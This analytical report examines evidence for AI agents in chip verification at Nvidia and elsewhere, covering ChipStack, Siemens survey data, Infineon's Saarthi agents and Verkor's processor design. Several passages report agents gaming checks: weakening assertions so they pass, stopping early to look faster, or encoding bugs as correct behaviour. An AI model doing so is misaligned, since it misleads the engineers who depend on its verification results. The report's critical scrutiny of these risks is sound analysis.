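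Tom's Hardware attributes the statement that "bug rates have stayed flat" to Cursor, while TechRadar's *Cursor claims more than 30,000 Nvidia engineers commit 3x more code* attributes it to Nvidia. Cursor presumably got its figures from Nvidia, but neither company seems to have published the data.

"Flat" could refer to the number of bugs per line or the number per month. Suppose the developers used to write a million lines a month containing 2,000 bugs, and their output then tripled. They would now produce 6,000 bugs a month if the number per line stayed flat. If the monthly number stayed flat, they would still produce 2,000, or a third as many per line. Readers of Tom's Hardware argued over this in the comments.

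TechRadar objects that the amount of code has never been a reliable sign of quality. The objection is stronger for chips. A designer who writes three times as much RTL for the same function has probably made the circuit worse, and has given the verification engineers more to check. Hardware mistakes also cost more to fix. Cursor could still help hardware teams with scripts and testbenches, which are ordinary code. Luio mentioned generating test cases, but he was talking about software development.

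TechRadar also links smaller GPU chips to Nvidia's use of AI tools but gives no figures. Cursor is unlikely to have caused any reduction in size. The AI-designed adders in Hopper probably saved less than 0.02% of the chip's area, so most of any reduction must have come from something else.

### Sixteen years of hardware work

NVIDIA reports that its internal AI agents "completed over 16 years' worth of hardware engineering work in a single ...". The figure comes from a case study promoting its "AI factory", the servers and software that run the agents. The agents supported more than 100 workflows, including troubleshooting regression data and reviewing verification plans, and answered over a million questions from engineers. The case study is undated, but it's probably from 2025 or later because the agents run on Blackwell servers.

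This is better evidence of routine use than Dally's remarks at GTC, because it names particular jobs in bug handling and verification. Reviewing a verification plan is a sensible job for a language model, which can compare the tests engineers intend to run with the specification and point out omissions. The risk is lower than with writing assertions, where a mistake could hide a bug, because a bad suggestion about the plan wastes only a few minutes.

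The agents did the equivalent of sixteen person-years of work, though, which is only 1.1 to 1.6% of what one GPU team of 1,000 to 1,500 people does in a year. That is a little below the "couple percent" that Dally said would make ChipNeMo worthwhile (Ward-Foxton, 2023, *Nvidia Trains LLM on Chip Design*). The agents' share of all Nvidia's hardware engineering must be lower still.

Nvidia doesn't explain how it arrived at 16 years, but the number of questions allows a rough check. Sixteen years is about 32,000 working hours, so if all of that came from answering a million questions, each answer would have saved less than two minutes. If a typical answer saved a senior designer ten minutes of explaining, the questions alone would have saved 83 years. So the estimate looks conservative, unless many of the questions were trivial or many of the answers were wrong. It would be too high if Nvidia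 counted the agents' output without subtracting the time engineers spent checking it.

Nvidia's agents now search more than 1.1 billion internal documents, according to the case study. The ChipNeMo chatbot in the 88-question test searched about 1,800. Nvidia names its Nemotron models as part of the new system but doesn't mention ChipNeMo or BugNeMo. General models with retrieval may therefore now do much of the work that Nvidia once trained specialized models to do.

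Huang said in July 2026 that his engineers would rather build agents than write code (TNW, *Jensen Huang says his engineers would rather build agents than write code*). That may be true, but TNW points out that the claim is also a persuasive advertisement for Nvidia's hardware.

### Agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens

Nvidia also works with the three main suppliers of EDA software, which are all building agents. Only the statements about Cadence clearly describe Nvidia using one:

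| Supplier | What the agent does in verification or debugging | Nvidia's role |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Plans tests, runs simulations and formal proofs, and debugs failures | User, and supplier of models and security software |
| Synopsys | Aims to carry out simulation and verification work | Partner in building it |
| Siemens | Coordinates many tools, including those for verification and emulation | Supplier of models and other software |

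Cadence's agent, ChipStack, reads a specification, writes RTL and a verification plan, runs the tests and proofs, and chooses its next step based on the results. Engineers can inspect its work and redirect it.

The statements about Nvidia's use of ChipStack don't quite agree. In February 2026, Cadence listed Nvidia among several companies with the agent "in early deployment". On 1 June, NVIDIA (2026) called itself the "first customer using ChipStack to autonomously verify its chip designs". But Cadence (2026) wrote in its own June announcement that each of Nvidia's engineers "will use ChipStack agents" to run hundreds of simulations. Most likely, some engineers were already trying it and Nvidia planned to give it to the rest. This also fits Dally's remark in March that Nvidia was still looking at how AI could speed up verification.

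In its announcement, Cadence promises "over 40X faster RTL validation cycles", which would cut a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. The two figures are equivalent, since 35 days divided by 40 is 21 hours. The 40X figure appears in the sentence about what Nvidia's engineers will do, so it reads as a forecast.

A large reduction in waiting time is plausible. Much of a five-week loop could consist of reports sitting in queues or engineers waiting for each other, and an agent can read logs at any hour. But an agent can't make the simulation run faster, and a 40-fold reduction in waiting doesn't imply an equal reduction in labour. An agent could also finish sooner by checking less. The best agent on DVBench met every criterion for only 21% of the designs, all of them far smaller than a GPU, so an engineer would still have a lot to review.

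The full announcement, *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design* in Design & Reuse, quotes Tim Costa, who runs Nvidia's computational engineering business. He praises the agent's security and says it gives customers a faster way to validate chips, but he doesn't describe any result at Nvidia.

In its June statement, Nvidia says much less about Synopsys, only that the two companies are working together on "always-on autonomous AI engineers for chip design". Neither this partnership nor Nvidia's use of Synopsys's ordinary simulator, VCS, shows that Nvidia uses Synopsys's agents.

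Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* gives the example of an engineer who asks the company's Fuse agent to characterise a cell library, says he is going to bed, and tells it to fix any problems itself. Characterisation means working out how each standard cell behaves under different voltages, temperatures and manufacturing conditions. Siemens reports that the agent makes characterisation more than ten times faster.

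"Self-verifying" here means that the agent checks each of its decisions with Siemens's own software, not that it verifies what a chip does. Siemens writes that such agents are "running in production", but it names Nvidia only as a technology partner.

### The gain from faster computers

In July 2026, Nvidia announced a speed-up in verification that doesn't come from AI. It is moving its EDA software to Vera, its own general-purpose processor (CPU). Nvidia reports "up to 1.5x higher performance" on selected workloads in Synopsys VCS, used for simulation, and Cadence Jasper, used for formal verification. It is also using Vera for layout, but has not published a speed-up for that work.

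Some of the coverage left out the qualifications. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports that both programs' performance improved by 1.5 times. ChannelLife, however, notes that Nvidia didn't disclose the full range of workloads it tested. The average gain could be well below 1.5 times.

Nvidia's post doesn't name the CPU it used for comparison. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Costa told journalists it was AMD's "Epyc Torrent", probably a mishearing of Turin, a server processor from 2024. The gain for Nvidia's engineers would be larger if Vera replaced older machines.

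A program that runs 1.5 times as fast finishes in two-thirds of the time. If an engineer's debugging cycle consists of an hour of simulation followed by two hours of reading signals and changing code, Vera would save 20 minutes of the three hours, or 11%. An AI tool that halved the time spent reading signals and changing code would save an hour. It could also save simulation time by choosing better tests, so that the engineer ran fewer simulations, but each would take as long as before.

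The gain from a faster CPU can be even smaller in formal verification, where the work often grows very quickly with the number of clock cycles the prover has to examine. If each extra cycle doubled the work, a CPU 1.5 times as fast couldn't examine even one more in the same time. A good helper fact from a language model might let the prover complete a proof that it couldn't complete on any faster CPU.

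The savings in computing are large, though. Cadence wrote that Nvidia spends billions of compute hours a year on verification. One billion hours would occupy about 114,000 processors for a year, and about 76,000 processors could do the same work in that time if they were 1.5 times as fast.

Faster CPUs also make agents more useful, because agents spend much of their time waiting for simulators. This makes the two effects harder to separate. If Nvidia's verification takes less time in 2027 than in 2025, Vera and ChipStack could both have contributed.

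Costa also said Vera was helping to design Rosa, the CPU Nvidia plans to launch in 2028. He meant that Rosa's engineers use software that runs on Vera, not that an AI is designing Rosa. In the same briefing, he said AI "helps engineers explore far more design alternatives", but he was describing the industry in general.

### Release schedule, staffing and the Blackwell flaw

Since 2024 Nvidia has aimed to release new data-centre hardware every year instead of about every two years. This doesn't necessarily mean that it designs chips faster. Even if each GPU still takes two years, Nvidia can release one every year by starting one every year, provided it has enough engineers for two projects at once. Some of the yearly releases are also improved versions of an existing GPU, which take less work. The schedule would be evidence about AI only if each project had become shorter or needed fewer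 people, and Nvidia hasn't published either figure. In July 2026, Burt was still describing engineers who spend years on simulation, verification and layout.

AI Magazine reports that Nvidia's workforce grew from 29,600 to 36,000 in one financial year, an increase of 22%, and quotes Huang as saying the company was "probably still about 10,000 short". A 2% gain in productivity across the company would be equivalent to the work of 720 employees, which would be impossible to spot in a year when the workforce grew by 6,400.

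Staff numbers mostly reflect how fast the business is growing, so Nvidia's hiring isn't evidence that AI has failed. If AI makes engineers more productive, Nvidia may also want more of them, because projects that used to be too expensive become worthwhile.

The Blackwell flaw of 2024 lowered manufacturing yield and wasn't a functional bug, so it is weak evidence against using AI in verification. It could in principle be evidence against AI layout tools, but Nvidia hasn't said whether any such tool was used on the affected part of the chip.

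The lack of news about serious functional bugs in recent Nvidia GPUs doesn't show that AI is preventing them. Engineers can work around many bugs in software, and the company has little reason to announce them. Industry surveys measure how often first silicon works, but Nvidia doesn't publish its own rate.

### What a convincing measurement would need

Customers of electronic design automation (EDA) companies are still debating whether AI is worth the money. Nvidia listed a panel at the July 2026 Design Automation Conference called "Is EDA AI Delivering on Its ROI Promise?" (return on investment), with speakers from Microsoft, Arm, Broadcom and Nvidia.

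Successive GPUs differ too much for a fair comparison, but Nvidia could compare similar blocks within one GPU. It could pair 40 blocks by size and type, pick one block from each pair at random, and give the engineers working on it an agent like ChipStack. Both groups of engineers would use the same computers and have to reach the same coverage.

If the hours spent on two similar blocks typically differ by 30% for reasons unrelated to AI, the average difference over 20 pairs would be uncertain by about 7%. That would be precise enough to detect a halving of the labour or a 40-fold reduction, but not a gain of 2%. Detecting a 2% gain would take about 900 pairs, more than any GPU is likely to provide.

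Bug reports are better suited to measuring small gains because there are so many. A model could route a random half of new reports while engineers routed the rest. Nvidia could then compare how long each report took to reach the person who fixed the bug. This would take little work, and it would test one of the few uses of AI that press accounts of Dally's GTC talk describe as already routine.

Verification hours should include the time engineers spend checking the agent's work and dismissing its false alarms. The 60-fold speed-up for Marco's timing agent does not include that time. Nvidia should also record how long each block takes from start to finish, since an agent could shorten that time without reducing engineers' labour, or the reverse.

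An agent that stops too early will appear to save time, so the trial would also have to count missed bugs. The most important ones escape to silicon, but each chip has few of them. If one group of blocks had two and the other had four, the difference could easily be chance. Bugs that turn up in emulation after a team has declared its block finished are more common and appear months earlier. Nvidia could compare those first, then add the bugs that escape to silicon over several chips.

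The 16-year figure may well leave out the time spent building the tools. If each of the 100 workflows took one engineer two months to set up, the total would be about 17 person-years, slightly more than the agents saved in that year. The agents could still save time overall if they stayed in use in later years, but engineers would also have to maintain them as Nvidia's designs and tools changed.

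## Evidence from other companies and industry surveys

Evidence from outside Nvidia supports Dally's claim that verification is the main bottleneck in chip design. It also suggests that AI agents can write many of the checks for a small circuit, but that an engineer usually has to correct and complete them. No other company seems to have published a trial comparing chip engineers' hours with and without AI, so how much time AI saves is as uncertain elsewhere as at Nvidia.

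### The Siemens and Wilson Research survey

The best-known survey of chip verification, which Siemens publishes with the Wilson Research Group, has run since 2007. The latest edition, Siemens Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on custom chips, the category that includes GPUs, and 284 worked on FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Many of the projects were CPUs, GPUs or AI accelerators, which makes the results more relevant to Nvidia.

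In a survey reported by Siemens Verification Academy, participants with custom-chip projects said verification took 49% of project time on average. In an earlier edition, apparently from 2024, verification engineers spent 47% of their time on debugging, more than on any other task, according to Sigasi. Multiplying the two figures puts debugging at about 23% of project time. A tool that halved debugging time might shorten a project by about 12%, and one that halved all verification time might shorten it by about 25%. The effect could be smaller because design and verification overlap.

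Verification probably takes up a larger share of the labour than of the time. Zheng and colleagues cite the 2024 edition for an average peak team of about 14 verification engineers and 12 designers, with the designers also spending half their time on verification. That is equivalent to 20 of the 26 people, or 77%, working on verification. SemiWiki reports that processor projects have about five verification engineers for every designer, which would raise the share to 92%. These estimates leave out architects and layout engineers, but they suggest that AI could save more verification labour on a GPU than on a typical chip.

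Only 5% of the custom-chip participants, or about 16 people, reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the chip went into production without another round of manufacture. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, even if only 300 people answered the question in 2024. But the measure counts another round for any reason as a failure, presumably including Nvidia's change to a Blackwell mask, although the chip was functional.

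Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, warns in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that the data don't establish a cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for extra rounds, but participants also blamed firmware, power, clocking and security. Siemens Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that a product can fail when its parts interact, even if every block passes its proofs and reaches its coverage targets. If that is right, AI tools that write better checks for single blocks will leave much of the problem unsolved.

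The 2026 edition was the first with figures on AI. Siemens Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants, about 500 people, used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0%, about 54, described it as broadly integrated across verification. The leading uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The main barriers were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results, while cost was less of a problem. This resembles Dally's account at GTC, in which AI reportedly already handled bug reports but faster verification was still a goal.

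### How far to trust the survey

A survey like this is good evidence of what engineers do, but it doesn't reliably show how well their methods work. Participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits of AI, but these are impressions rather than measurements from project records. Siemens also defined AI broadly enough to include older machine learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% isn't the share using language models. An engineer whose simulator uses a ten-year-old algorithm to choose tests could count as an AI user.

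The fall in first-silicon success suggests that AI, however widely engineers now use it, hasn't yet solved the industry's main problem. The fall doesn't show that AI is making verification worse, because there are no earlier AI figures to compare and the mix of chips in the survey has changed.

Some of the other results are surprisingly extreme. For example, 98% of the FPGA participants who answered reported at least one significant bug in a finished product. That may be true, or some participants may have counted minor bugs as significant.

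Comparing the Siemens survey with its older editions is risky because Siemens changed how it finds participants. Siemens Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that Siemens recruited from industry lists until 2022 and has used a company that supplies qualified participants since 2024. However, Siemens Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes that year's participants as a random sample from industry lists, which doesn't quite match. Many participants also skipped certain questions in 2024. If the question on first-silicon success was one of them, the 14.4% figure is less reliable.

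Siemens also has a commercial interest in the results. In 2024 it wrote the questions and analysed the answers, though it left its own customer list out of the sample to reduce bias. It now advises chip companies to replace separate AI tools with connected workflows, and it sells AI agents for verification (I-Connect007's *Siemens Accelerates Integrated Circuit Design and Verification with Agentic AI*). The 9% figure is useful to its sales staff because it implies that most customers still have tools to buy.

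The emphasis on whole systems also suits Siemens, which sells machines for testing them. In April, Siemens (2026) announced with Nvidia that one of these machines had captured trillions of clock cycles in days, before the chip had been manufactured. (A 2 GHz GPU runs a trillion cycles in about eight minutes.) These commercial interests are a reason to be wary of Siemens' explanations and advice, but they give little reason to doubt the 49%.

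### Infineon's verification agents

Infineon has published unusually detailed results on agents for formal verification. *Saarthi*, by Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, describes the company's first system. One agent reads the specification and writes a verification plan, others turn the plan into assertions, and critic agents look for mistakes. The system then runs a formal tool, analyzes the counterexamples and measures coverage. In later versions, an engineer steps in if the agents are still stuck after five rounds.

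In an early test on a FIFO, a small memory that works as a queue, the formal tool proved 43% of the assertions a model wrote on its first attempt (probably three out of seven). After the model received feedback, the tool proved all of them. But a model can get an assertion to pass by weakening it. In *Saarthi*'s (2025) benchmark results, GPT-4 Turbo had a higher average share of proven assertions than GPT-4o, but its assertions covered less of the design.

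Gadde, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!*, give the clearest account of how much human help the agents needed. Their agents used GPT-4o to write both the RTL and the assertions for five small designs:

| Design | Assertions with counterexamples, agents alone | Coverage, agents alone | Coverage after human help | Minutes of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection (CRC) | 8 of 16 | 73% | 100% | 55 |
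| Error correction (ECC) | 8 of 19 | 94% | 96% | 50 |
| Queue (FIFO) | 11 of 20 | 92% | 97% | 35 |
| State machine (Lemming) | 3 of 18 | 96% | 97% | 30 |
| Timer | 22 of 42 | 84% | 96% | 45 |

Before the engineers helped, the formal tool had found 52 counterexamples to 115 assertions. After they helped, every assertion passed, and the only uncovered code could never run. The minutes include time spent repairing the RTL, which was incomplete or wrong for three of the designs at every setting the team tried.

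Less than an hour of help per design is encouraging, but Gadde and colleagues don't report how long an engineer would have taken alone, and an experienced one could verify a simple queue fairly quickly. They also point out that checking an AI's design may take a different kind of mental effort from checking a colleague's, because the engineer has to understand how the agents tend to go wrong.

A later version added agents that look for uncovered code and write more checks for it. Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, tested it without human help on five designs, including one of Infineon's own automotive blocks. These are the results with GPT-5, before and after adding the new agents:

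| Design | Checks written | Share proven | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | 23 → 35 | 96% → 80% | 70% → 92% |
| Signal filter | 28 → 33 | 54% → 79% | 72% → 81% |
| Bus interface | 38 → 80 | 55% → 42% | 46% → 54% |
| Automotive block | 35 → 89 | 62% → 52% | 73% → 79% |
| Memory scheduler | 22 → 103 | 45% → 90% | 46% → 68% |

The automotive block is the most relevant to Nvidia because it is a company's private design, and it gained the least. Coverage rose by six points, while the number of unproven checks rose from about 13 to 43. Pothireddypalli and colleagues write that this block changed the most, but that is true only with Llama 3.3, a weaker model that started at 6%. With GPT-4.1, it gained less than three points.

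Higher coverage may also overstate progress. The new agents start from the uncovered RTL, so, like STELLAR, they can write assertions that encode a bug as correct behaviour.

Infineon's other 2026 results are mixed. Viswambharan and colleagues also had agents try to fill gaps in coverage. Coverage of reachable code rose from 34% to 85% on one of their seven designs but didn't rise on the other six. *Saarthi for AGI* (2026) reports a 70% improvement in the accuracy of assertions on problems from Nvidia's CVDP benchmark, and half as many rounds to reach the coverage target. The 70% is probably relative, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 68%, for example, or from 20% to 34%.

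### A processor from a 219-word specification

In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that an agent had designed a whole processor. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent turned a 219-word requirements document into several versions of a RISC-V processor in 12 hours, without human help. RISC-V is a public standard for the instructions a processor executes. The agent wrote the RTL and testbench, fixed bugs and produced a layout ready for manufacture. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* calls the company "Verkoran" and dates the paper to April, but the paper itself gives the name as Verkor and the date as 11 March.

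The agent checked its processor in simulation against Spike, a public program that models how a RISC-V processor should behave. The chip's clock speed of 1.48 GHz was calculated from the layout, because nobody manufactured the chip.

This result is more convincing than a good score on DVBench, where agents write their own reference models and can build their misunderstandings into them. Verkor's agent couldn't do this with Spike, which it didn't write. Even so, simulation doesn't prove the processor correct.

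The 219 words also make the task sound harder than it was. The RISC-V standard runs to hundreds of pages, and a language model has probably learned much of it in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up paper, reports a related objection from people in the industry that the models may have seen public RISC-V designs. It also lists weaknesses of the first system, including poor reasoning about architecture, poor understanding of timing and the need for a very precise specification. These would be serious problems in a GPU project, where architects start with incomplete requirements and have to decide what to build.

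Verkor's processor is also tiny, with a layout 70 micrometres on each side. About 160,000 copies would fit in the area of an 800-square-millimetre GPU (ignoring differences in manufacturing process). Designing a GPU takes far less than 160,000 times the work, because most of it consists of repeated blocks. But a GPU's blocks have to share memory and work at the same time, which can cause bugs that a single small processor doesn't have.

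The follow-up partly addresses the worry about copying. In 80 hours, the newer agent built an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data a language model stores while it generates text. The training data presumably contained far fewer public designs for such accelerators than for RISC-V processors.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that extended a simple processor and tested versions of it on an FPGA board, which is closer to testing a finished chip than simulation is. The recorded work includes 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and four runs on the board. The agents did the detailed engineering, but a person still did much of an architect's job by setting the goals, suggesting directions such as executing several instructions at once, approving the work and deciding when to stop.

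### Machine-checked proofs for software

AI has gone further in software verification. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the library. By comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a secure operating system, although that proof covered much more of what the software is supposed to do.

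The same method of establishing trust applies directly to hardware, because a formal tool rejects a model's false helper facts. A model that writes good proofs could help most with arithmetic circuits, by doing some of the work for which Centaur needed specialists.

Choosing what to prove is harder for chips than for software. One property in Anthropic's project is that a program can't crash with a memory error. Nearly every program should have this property, so nobody has to work it out from a specification. Chips have some general rules too, such as that a queue must never overflow, and Sigasi reports growing use of formal tools that check for common problems automatically. But a rule like the four-cycle limit on grants has to come from the specification for that particular circuit.

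The proofs also have limits that would matter a lot for a GPU. The proofs for one library for RISC-V chips cover only single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, and inputs up to a set size. A GPU does thousands of things at once, and many of its worst bugs depend on the order in which they happen. A similar proof for a GPU block might cover only the first 50 clock cycles, and a bug that occurs only when a queue is full could take longer than that to appear.

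### What is likely to hold at Nvidia

Nvidia's reported use of AI on bug reports is believable partly because debugging is a leading use of AI across the industry, and Nvidia has better access to models and computers than most companies. Nvidia's agents can probably also draft assertions and find gaps in coverage on modest blocks, since Infineon's agents could do this with GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are no longer the best models.

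There is much less outside support for verification without engineers. Infineon's agents left many checks unproven, and Verkor's success depended on a public standard and a ready-made reference program. These results don't make Cadence's promise to Nvidia of a verification loop 40 times faster look likely, but they don't refute it, because neither company measured such a loop.

Nvidia could do better than these companies because its agents can search more than a billion internal documents and it has an executable model of each GPU that could be used as Spike was. It could also do worse, because a GPU team of 1,000 to 1,500 people is about 40 to 60 times the size of the survey's average team of designers and verification engineers, which suggests there is much more to coordinate.

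The engineers' skill could also raise or lower the benefit, because experienced engineers dismiss bad assertions quickly but also write good ones quickly without help. The 30 to 55 minutes that Infineon's engineers spent on each small design therefore can't be scaled up to a GPU block. Correcting an assertion about a GPU's memory system could require understanding several other teams' work, rather than just a single queue.
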